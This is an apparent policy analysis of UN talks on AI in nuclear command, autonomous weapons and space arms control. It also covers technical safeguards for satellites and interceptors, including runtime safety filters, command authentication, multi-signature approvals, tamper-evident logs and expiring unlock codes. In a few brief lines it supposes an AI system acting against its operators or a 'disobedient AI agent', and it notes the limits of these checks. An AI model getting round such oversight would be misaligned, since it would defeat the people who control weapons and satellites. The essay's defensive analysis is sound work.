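The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, mainly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems will never initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

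All nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution or abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) describes their reasons. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan also abstained because it thought the text overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how countries run those systems and how much they reveal about them.

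The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the only benefits the text mentions concern disarmament, such as verifying it. But it is a weak reason to vote no, because the resolution doesn't forbid AI in nuclear command. Russia's objection is stronger, because only the nuclear powers know how their systems work. However, leaving the subject to them would give the other 184 members of the United Nations no say in a risk they share.

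Most of these governments accept some form of human control, but they differ over how much of the decision-making process it has to cover. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain also pledge human control over the actions that inform such a decision, as the United States did in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

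The narrower Biden–Xi version is easier to promise, but it would not have helped much in a case like the 1983 false alarm, where the danger came from the warning itself. The statement also gave neither side a way to check that the other was complying.

Resolution 80/23 kept the subject on the First Committee's agenda for 2026. In the debate on 19 October, the Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained the year before but was again supporting the narrow version.

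The broadest statement comes from countries without nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference. In their declaration, they warn about AI in early-warning, command and communications systems and call on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*.

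### Two years to write rules on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons have gone furthest. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on a text in September 2026, after more than ten years of discussion. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that October. That was seven more than in the committee's vote a year earlier.

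On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the convention's members gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

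About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The American delegation had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported the same month. Russia also disputed the rules of procedure, forcing the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing law of armed conflict already covers these weapons.

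In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, but there is more reason for pessimism because the convention decides by consensus among 128 parties, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028.

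Some observers want to move the talks outside the convention, as governments did to write strong treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. They would probably stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too, and they are the countries most likely to put interceptors in orbit.

An orbital interceptor that selects missiles and fires at them without human approval fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon, but new rules might not restrict it. The talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapons, and a government could argue that destroying a missile in space kills nobody. The convention also applies to armed conflicts, so its rules might not cover an interceptor that mistakenly hits another country's space launch in peacetime.

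Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones governments can only regulate. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. An interceptor that targets rockets would be restricted unless its behaviour is unpredictable, in which case it would be banned. Humanitarian law protects people from the effects of attacks, but the main danger of an orbital interceptor is that a mistaken shot starts a war.

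### Military AI in general

The broadest talks have the least authority. Resolution 80/58, adopted on the same day as 80/23, led to a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. The United States did not attend, Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little beyond the need to meet again.

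The United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but against this one in 2025. Its delegation said the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution only called for more discussion, so the delegation was objecting to what that discussion might result in.

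Outside the United Nations, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a non-binding commitment that affirmed human oversight of military AI, called for risk assessments and thorough testing, and promised openness about how armed forces use AI to make decisions. Fewer than half of the countries represented signed it, and the United States and China declined, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). The United States had signed at the earlier summits.

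Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", a standard puzzle in game theory. Imagine that two rivals each choose whether to restrain their military AI, with these invented scores for how well each side does:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival does not |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| **You show restraint** | 3 | 0 |
| **You do not** | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores one point more by abandoning restraint, whatever its rival does. Both therefore abandon it and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had shown restraint.

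The strength of this dilemma depends on what a government would give up by keeping people in control. A country gains little by letting software launch its nuclear missiles, because keeping a person in charge protects it from its own false alarms whatever its rivals do. This may be why several nuclear states made promises about human control without waiting for a treaty. The dilemma is much stronger for interceptors that have to hit a missile in its boost phase. Allowing 30 seconds for a human decision can more than double the number of interceptors a defence needs, so a government that kept the delay while its rival dropped it would be at a serious disadvantage.

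### Two ways to limit weapons in space

The fourth set of talks goes back to the 1980s, when the General Assembly began adopting a yearly resolution against an arms race in outer space. In 2025 only the United States and Israel voted against it. Raju reports that the American delegation objected to the text's mention of a draft treaty from Russia and China, which the delegation regards as "a failure".

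Russia and China first presented that draft in 2008 and updated it in 2014. Its parties would promise not to place any weapon in orbit and not to use or threaten force against objects in space. It defines a space weapon broadly, as any object in space built or converted to damage or disrupt other objects in space, in the air or on the ground. The main US objections are that the definition is inadequate, that the draft covers only some of the threats to satellites, and that it contains no robust way to check compliance. The last two are the strongest, because the draft would let countries keep ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which Russia and China both have, and it leaves verification to a possible later protocol.

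The United States also has a reason to oppose the draft, which would ban the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome whether a person or software fires them. If Reuters' sources are right about the Shiyan-33 test of October 2026, China has tried out the kind of weapon that its own draft would ban from orbit.

Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and many European countries prefer to restrict behaviour rather than objects. They point out that the same hardware can be harmless or hostile. A robotic arm built to remove debris, for example, could also break another country's satellite. Rules on behaviour could prohibit harmful uses of the arm without countries having to agree on whether it is a weapon, as they would under a weapons ban. However, such rules would let countries stockpile weapons in orbit as long as they did not misuse them.

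Since 2025, a UN working group open to all members has discussed both approaches. It merged two rival groups that the General Assembly had planned. Its first session, in April 2025, stalled over procedure. *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025) describes the programme the group adopted that July, which has one track for possible treaties and another for voluntary measures. This arrangement keeps both camps in the talks, but many subjects appear in both tracks.

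The camps also disagree about what the existing law means. Russia told the group that interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's duty of "due regard" would amount to revising the treaty. It also suggested that international law governs space only in peacetime, which would remove the protection that the law of armed conflict gives civilian satellites. Britain and several other European states answered that governments interpret treaties all the time, and that agreeing on their meaning makes miscalculation less likely. They have the better case, because a duty that nobody may interpret can't guide an owner who wants to move a satellite close to another.

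The group met again from 6 to 10 July 2026. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), many delegations stressed the value of sharing information, and several wanted special protection for satellites that civilians and aid workers depend on. The foundation proposed voluntary steps, such as registering military satellites promptly, giving notice of manoeuvres and close approaches where possible, and not approaching other countries' satellites without their consent. Russia's behaviour since then shows that voluntary steps can do little alone. In October Kosmos-2612 spent four days beside an Iceye satellite, and by December Russia had stopped registering its military satellites.

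### The pledge not to smash satellites

The clearest success so far is a pledge, made by individual governments, not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. The United States made it in April 2022, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces in orbit. More than 30 countries have since done the same. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to join them. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, only the United States has made the pledge.

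The promise is easy to keep and check, partly because it is narrow. It concerns tests, and a country may still own the missiles, aim them past a satellite or use them in war. It does not cover weapons fired from orbit. China's test in October 2026 would not have broken it even if China had signed, and the tests that the companies building Golden Dome's interceptors are due to start in 2027 would not break it either.

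### Where the talks leave gaps

The four sets of talks overlap, but each stops short of the situations that worry people most about AI and satellites.

| Situation | Nearest text or proposal | What it leaves out |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| An orbital interceptor fires without human approval | Geneva talks on autonomous weapons; the Russian–Chinese draft | The Geneva rules have no agreed scope, and Washington rejects the draft |
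| Software steers a satellite close to another country's | Voluntary notice of close approaches | Who or what may decide on the approach |
| A hacker takes command of a satellite | Calls to protect civilian satellites | Any duty to secure the command link |
| A faction sends a false nuclear order | Resolution 80/23 | Which humans must be in control |
| An AI system acts against its operators | Resolution 80/23, for nuclear weapons only | Satellites and all other weapons |

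In its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly expressed concern about their spread "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A 2024 draft on military AI listed the same risk, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Both texts treat the problem as somebody selling or giving a weapon to the wrong people. Neither covers an intruder who takes control of a weapon while it is still in its owner's possession.

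Resolution 80/23 comes closer to addressing the risk that a rogue actor seizes control. Its opening paragraphs express concern that "exploitation or intrusion" could make an AI system produce misleading output and lead to the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But the resolution's remedy is human control, which does little to stop a person who has seized the system. It would be more useful in that case if it called for control by more than one lawfully appointed person.

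Delegates in the space working group have often dismissed hacking as an "Earth problem", according to Samson and West. Most attacks start on Earth, but one that reaches a control centre can also affect the satellites. In 2025 an unnamed government blocked the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich from attending. Clémence Poirier, who works at the center, counted that year's cyber operations against the space sector.

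For 2026, the group planned to discuss the deliberate destruction of satellites, services that civilians need, the placement of weapons in orbit, and close approaches, but not autonomy. The Geneva talks deal with weapons, so neither set of talks covers how an unarmed satellite decides by itself how near to fly to another.

### Why it is hard to check a promise about software

Arms control has worked best when one side could count what the other had promised to limit. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads on missiles. Inspectors can't verify human control by counting. An interceptor that waits for an officer's approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can switch it from one to the other with a software update. Even an inspector who had read the whole program couldn't be sure that the interceptor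 was still running it a few days later.

Nuclear command systems are even harder to check. Mennesson and Harjani note that governments build these systems to be isolated and opaque, and are reluctant to disclose anything about them. Governments have good reason for this, since an inspector who learned how a country confirms its launch orders would also learn how to forge or block them. They could exchange descriptions of their procedures without much risk, but that wouldn't prove they follow them.

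Checking matters because it can change the result of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two rivals play it once a year for ten years. If both show restraint throughout, each scores 30. If one cheats in secret and its rival drops its own restraint after *k* years, when it finds out, the cheat scores

4k + 1 × (10 − k)

This comes to 13 if the rival notices after one year and 28 if it takes six. Cheating benefits a country only if it stays hidden for about seven of the ten years. A treaty can therefore work with imperfect inspections, as long as they have a good chance of catching a cheat within a few years. Governments could probably detect interceptors in orbit in that time, because a defence needs hundreds or thousands of them and other countries would see the launches. They would struggle to detect a line of code that lets those interceptors fire by themselves.

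Governments can verify some behaviour in orbit, but not all of it. Radars in several countries can see the debris of a destructive test, so nobody could break the anti-satellite pledge unnoticed. They can also see one satellite approach another, but not whether a person or a program was flying it. A rule on close approaches would therefore have to cover both cases, and the minimum distance it set would have to be larger than the tracking errors. Estimates of how near Kosmos-2612 came to the Iceye satellite ran from 26 metres to 5 km. Governments would still be arguing about whether Russia had broken a 1 km limit, but it would clearly have broken a 50 km one.

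## Which safeguards answer which risk?

No single safeguard covers every danger, and some that reduce one danger increase another. For example, letting a satellite act on its own when an enemy jams its radio link also helps anyone who has seized control of the satellite. The table matches the main proposals to the dangers they address.

| Danger | Safeguard | Main cost | What it misses |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
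| Accident or escalation | Firing rules written and rehearsed in advance | Some shots never happen | Cases nobody imagined |
| Faulty learned controller | A simple program that overrides it | Fuel and time | Wrong sensor data |
| Intruder | Authenticated commands, separate networks | Keys to protect and replace | Someone already inside the control centre |
| Insider, company or AI system | Several approvals, split suppliers, logs, command limits | Slower action | A group that agrees, or that a forgery fools |
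| Misreading by a rival | Notice of close approaches, hotlines | Less secrecy | A rival that lies or does not answer |

### Rules written before the crisis

A written firing rule turns a judgement into a list of conditions. For an orbital interceptor, the list might require that no government has announced a space launch from the site, that the rocket is heading towards American territory, and that an officer has switched the system to automatic. Each condition prevents some mistakes but also rules out some shots. For example, requiring a radar to confirm the satellite's warning would guard against a false alarm like the one in 1983 but rule out most boost-phase shots.

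Gopalaswamy and Dant want such rules, and the means to rehearse them, in place before the first interceptor enters service. They say the military already buys the necessary capabilities through existing contracts, so the government only has to require them. The government has begun some of this work. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the command software and the links between sensors and weapons. But testing whether tracking data reaches a launcher doesn't show whether the launcher should fire. The task force preparing Golden Dome for use has met with about 300 people since February to work out how the system will operate. In October its deputy commander, Colonel Kevin Stonerook, said "there's a lot we still have to figure out", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes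 shape* (2026).

The Space Force could begin rehearsing cheaply by running the software on real rocket launches with no interceptor connected, but it would take a long time to show that the software was reliable. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. A year of 250 space launches without a mistake would show only that the rate was below 1.2 per cent. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 launches, or 120 years at that pace. Simulations can provide enough trials, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

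The June 2026 article in The Space Review calls for an "authority architecture", a fixed scheme for what a machine may decide and who answers for it. It has three steps:

1. Space Force doctrine sets the thresholds beyond which a satellite may act alone, and names who is responsible if it acts wrongly.
2. Designers build locks into the hardware from the start, because adding them to finished satellites would probably fail.
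3. The satellite records every decision it makes while out of contact, in a form nobody can secretly alter, and commanders review the record once the link returns.

The first step works best if rivals don't know the thresholds and so can't exploit them. The third cannot prevent a mistake but may help explain one. The second is the most urgent because the orbital interceptors are still prototypes. Guetlein could now add, at little cost, a test to the competition's four gates to check that an interceptor refuses a wrong target.

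Others think the United States already has too many restrictions. CSIS's *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space* argues that very senior officials still make decisions that commanders should make. According to Breaking Defense's *US loosens some rules for offensive counterspace ops, wargaming* (2025), the government has already passed some of this authority to US Space Command. Delegating to commanders lets more people start a fight, but it may reduce the need to delegate to software. If approval takes one call to an officer on duty instead of a chain of calls to the White House, a person can decide in many cases that now seem too fast for human approval.

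### A small program that overrules a large one

Runtime assurance uses a small program to monitor a neural network, because engineers can often prove more about the program than about the network. The safety filter in Jain and Linares's docking test was an example. If a command from the learned controller would take the craft past a safety limit, the filter replaced it with the closest command that would not.

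Suppose a 12 kg inspection satellite has thrusters that push with one newton, so it can slow down by 0.083 m/s each second. It must stay at least 15 m from the centre of the satellite it is inspecting. It may approach only as fast as it can still stop in the distance left:

closing speed ≤ √(2 × braking per second × distance left)

At 50 m from the centre, the craft has 35 m in which to stop before the 15 m line, so its closing speed limit is 2.4 m/s. At 20 m, it has 5 m left and the limit is 0.9 m/s. If the network commands more forward thrust when the craft is at 50 m and closing at 2.4 m/s, the program applies full braking, and the craft stops at the 15 m line about 29 seconds later. If the craft were closing at 1 m/s, the program would allow the same command.

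*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this rule and others in a simulator. Another rule required the craft to avoid hitting its target even if its thrusters failed for the next 500 seconds. The team trained ten networks with the safety program and ten without, and tested each on the same 100 inspections.

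| | Without the program | With the program |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Time spent breaking any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time spent inside the collision distance | 0.144% | 0% |
| Delta-v per inspection | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Length of an inspection | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

The craft still broke some limits because the limits occasionally conflicted. The team had decided in advance that the program could break any limit except the collision distance. The extra 5 m/s matters because a small satellite with enough fuel for 100 m/s of velocity changes over its lifetime would use an extra twentieth of that fuel on each inspection.

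The safety program needs little computing power. In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) ran it with a learned controller on a small microcontroller, and each step took about 28 of the 100 milliseconds available. In their simulated docking, a network that only copied an expert controller left the permitted approach corridor, while the version trained with the safety rules and flown with the program stayed inside it.

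The best evidence from real hardware comes from flights of a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps checking whether a prepared escape manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the program blends more of the escape manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. The aircraft stayed within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, including ones in which the pilot deliberately tried to break them. But the pilot was human, so the flights did not test the program against a neural network's mistakes.

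Runtime assurance fails when the program receives wrong data. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested small drones with poor satellite navigation. Overriding the learned controller's commands made the drones no safer. Letting the controller react to a worst-case estimate of the other aircraft's position cut near collisions by 90 per cent. DART's collision-avoidance software had a similar weakness in 2005.

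The method also needs a limit that sensors can measure, so a program can enforce "stay 15 m away" but not "fire only at enemy missiles".

### Checking who sent the command

Authentication is the first defence against an intruder. The control centre and the satellite share a secret key. Before sending a command, a computer on the ground combines the command, a running number and the key in a standard calculation, and attaches the result as a tag. The satellite repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the tags match and the number is higher than the last one it accepted.

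The satellite's owner then has to look after the keys. If a fault or a mistake destroys one, the satellite may never accept another command. Some designers therefore include an emergency mode that accepts commands without a tag, but an intruder who finds that mode can use it without the key.

Authentication also can't stop an intruder inside the control centre, because the computers there attach valid tags to whatever the intruder types. The Viasat intruders, for example, got in through a badly configured remote-access device. Operators can make such attacks harder by separating their networks and keeping the key in a sealed device that no ordinary computer can read.

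European law requires more of commercial operators than American law does. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers ground stations and control centres that support space services. Larger operators must manage their cyber risks and report a serious incident within 24 hours. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act that would, from 2030, extend security duties to the satellites themselves, including those of foreign companies that sell services in Europe.

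In the United States, protecting commercial satellites' command links is still voluntary. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been writing a cybersecurity standard into its contracts, but the standard covers companies' computer networks, not the links.

Golden Dome will connect many systems, which gives an intruder more places to break in. The task force planned to have its first cyber protection and "passive anomaly detection" working by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily. Passive detection flags unusual activity, but someone still has to stop the intruder. Brookings also calls for a global cybersecurity protocol for space, and says some experts want operators to share news of attacks in real time. Sharing this news would help most with flaws in equipment that many companies use.

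### Making one controller insufficient

Nuclear launch crews already work in pairs, and satellite owners could apply the same idea to software. A satellite could reject any order not signed by, say, three of five officials, each with a separate key. Suppose each official has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in time and a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal or having had their key stolen.

| Signatures needed | A lawful order gets through | Enough keys are in the wrong hands |
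| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All 5 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring signatures from three of five officials is far safer than requiring one, and hardly slower. As with launch crews, the figures assume that the officials fail independently. They would be of little use if the signatures came from five copies of one AI model, which would tend to make the same mistakes.

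For a boost-phase defence, the requirement for extra approvals has to apply before any launch, when someone switches the system to automatic, changes its firing rules or sends it new software. Those steps take hours or days, so the approvals would add little delay.

Owners can also limit how much any one controller can do. The sealed device that holds the key could be set to sign at most 500 manoeuvre orders an hour. Starlink's satellites together make about 48 avoidance manoeuvres an hour, so the limit would rarely interfere with normal operations, but a hijacker would need 20 hours to move 10,000 satellites. The same limit would slow down a faulty or disobedient AI agent. Sending new software to a few satellites at a time would also limit the spread of errors like the one that cut off Starlink users in July 2025, though urgent security fixes would take longer to reach the whole fleet.

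A company's owner can change limits like these, so other safeguards have to bind the company. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to publish open standards for the software that assigns interceptors, and to hire a neutral firm to connect everyone's equipment. No single supplier could then make demands by threatening to cut off the system. But the neutral firm would have access to everything, and more suppliers would give attackers more places to break in. The Missile Defense Agency has already qualified over 2,400 companies to compete for missile defence work.

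For satellite services, The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* proposes contracts, agreed in peacetime, that set out who gets priority in a crisis, when the government may override the company and what it pays for doing so. Such a contract might have settled in advance whether Musk could cut off Ukrainian troops. It would also give an official the power to override the company, which would make that post valuable to anyone planning a coup. The several-signature rule should therefore apply to that official too.

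Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide a seizure. Each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint, and an outside body that holds the latest one can detect the change. According to *Decisions without deciders*, a useful log needs to record what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it considered and how it scored them, and which version of the model was running. An explanation written afterwards by a second AI model can't replace these records, because it may be plausible but false.

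The article compares this with the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic records for high-risk uses such as hiring. It describes those duties as already in force, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and the Act exempts military systems. Logs also show a neural network's scores but not the reasons for them, and they come too late to stop an interceptor.

### Telling the other side

If an operator gave notice before bringing its satellite close to another, the other satellite's owner would know who was coming, when, how near and whom to call, and would have less reason to suspect an attack. The operator would give up some secrecy, so a state that wants to spy on a satellite is unlikely to give notice. But if notice became normal, an unannounced approach would be a warning sign.

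One precedent is a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Such notices help only if they reach the people on duty. On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not heard, and for a few minutes they saw what could have been a missile from a submarine. Aides reportedly activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket's path showed that it was no threat. Automatic defences could receive such notices directly, but they would need a way to detect an attacker who announces a satellite launch and then fires a missile.

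Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China agreed on a separate link for space in 2015. A hotline suits slow events, such as one satellite shadowing another for days. It can't help during a boost-phase shot, but after a mistaken shot it could be the quickest way to prevent retaliation. It works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

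An American officer calling to explain that software fired by mistake also needs to know why it fired. If the software kept no record, the officer could say only that nobody had intended it, and an attacker would say the same. A log showing the false reading would make the explanation easier to believe.

### When the lock stops the defender

The Space Review article calls for locks on autonomous satellites, but also for the freedom to act when an enemy cuts their links. For weapons, these two aims conflict. If an orbital interceptor can't fire until it receives an unlocking code from the ground, a hijacker without the code can't fire it, but neither can a lawful commander whose signal the enemy is jamming. The interceptors needed during an attack are those near the enemy's launch sites, where its jammers can reach them most easily.

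Let *h* be the yearly chance that, without the lock, someone unauthorised fires the weapons, and *W* the harm this would do. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a real attack, *j* the chance that jamming then blocks the code, and *D* the extra harm if the interceptors stay locked. The lock is worth having when

h × W > a × j × D

If *h* and *a* are both 1 in 1,000, *j* is one half, and an unopposed attack would do as much harm as a wrongful shot, the lock halves the expected harm. If the attack would do ten times as much harm as the shot, the lock raises the expected harm. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so governments choose partly according to which failure they fear more. Britain's submarine crews need no outside code to launch because an attack could destroy the people who would send it.

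Part of the conflict disappears if the lock covers only the weapon. A satellite could still use its small thrusters to dodge an approaching craft while out of contact, but would need a code to fire the motor that drives the interceptor at several kilometres per second. This would not help a satellite that needs to shoot to survive.

Another option is an unlock code that expires. Controllers could unlock each interceptor as it passed over friendly territory, and it would stay unlocked for, say, two hours, long enough to cross the area where the enemy is jamming. If a hijacker seized the interceptors but could not renew the code, the interceptors would lock within two hours. But they would also lock if an attack destroyed the control centres, and Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop that kind of attack. A code that lasted a week would keep the defence working for up to a week after such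 an attack, but stolen interceptors could stay armed for as long.
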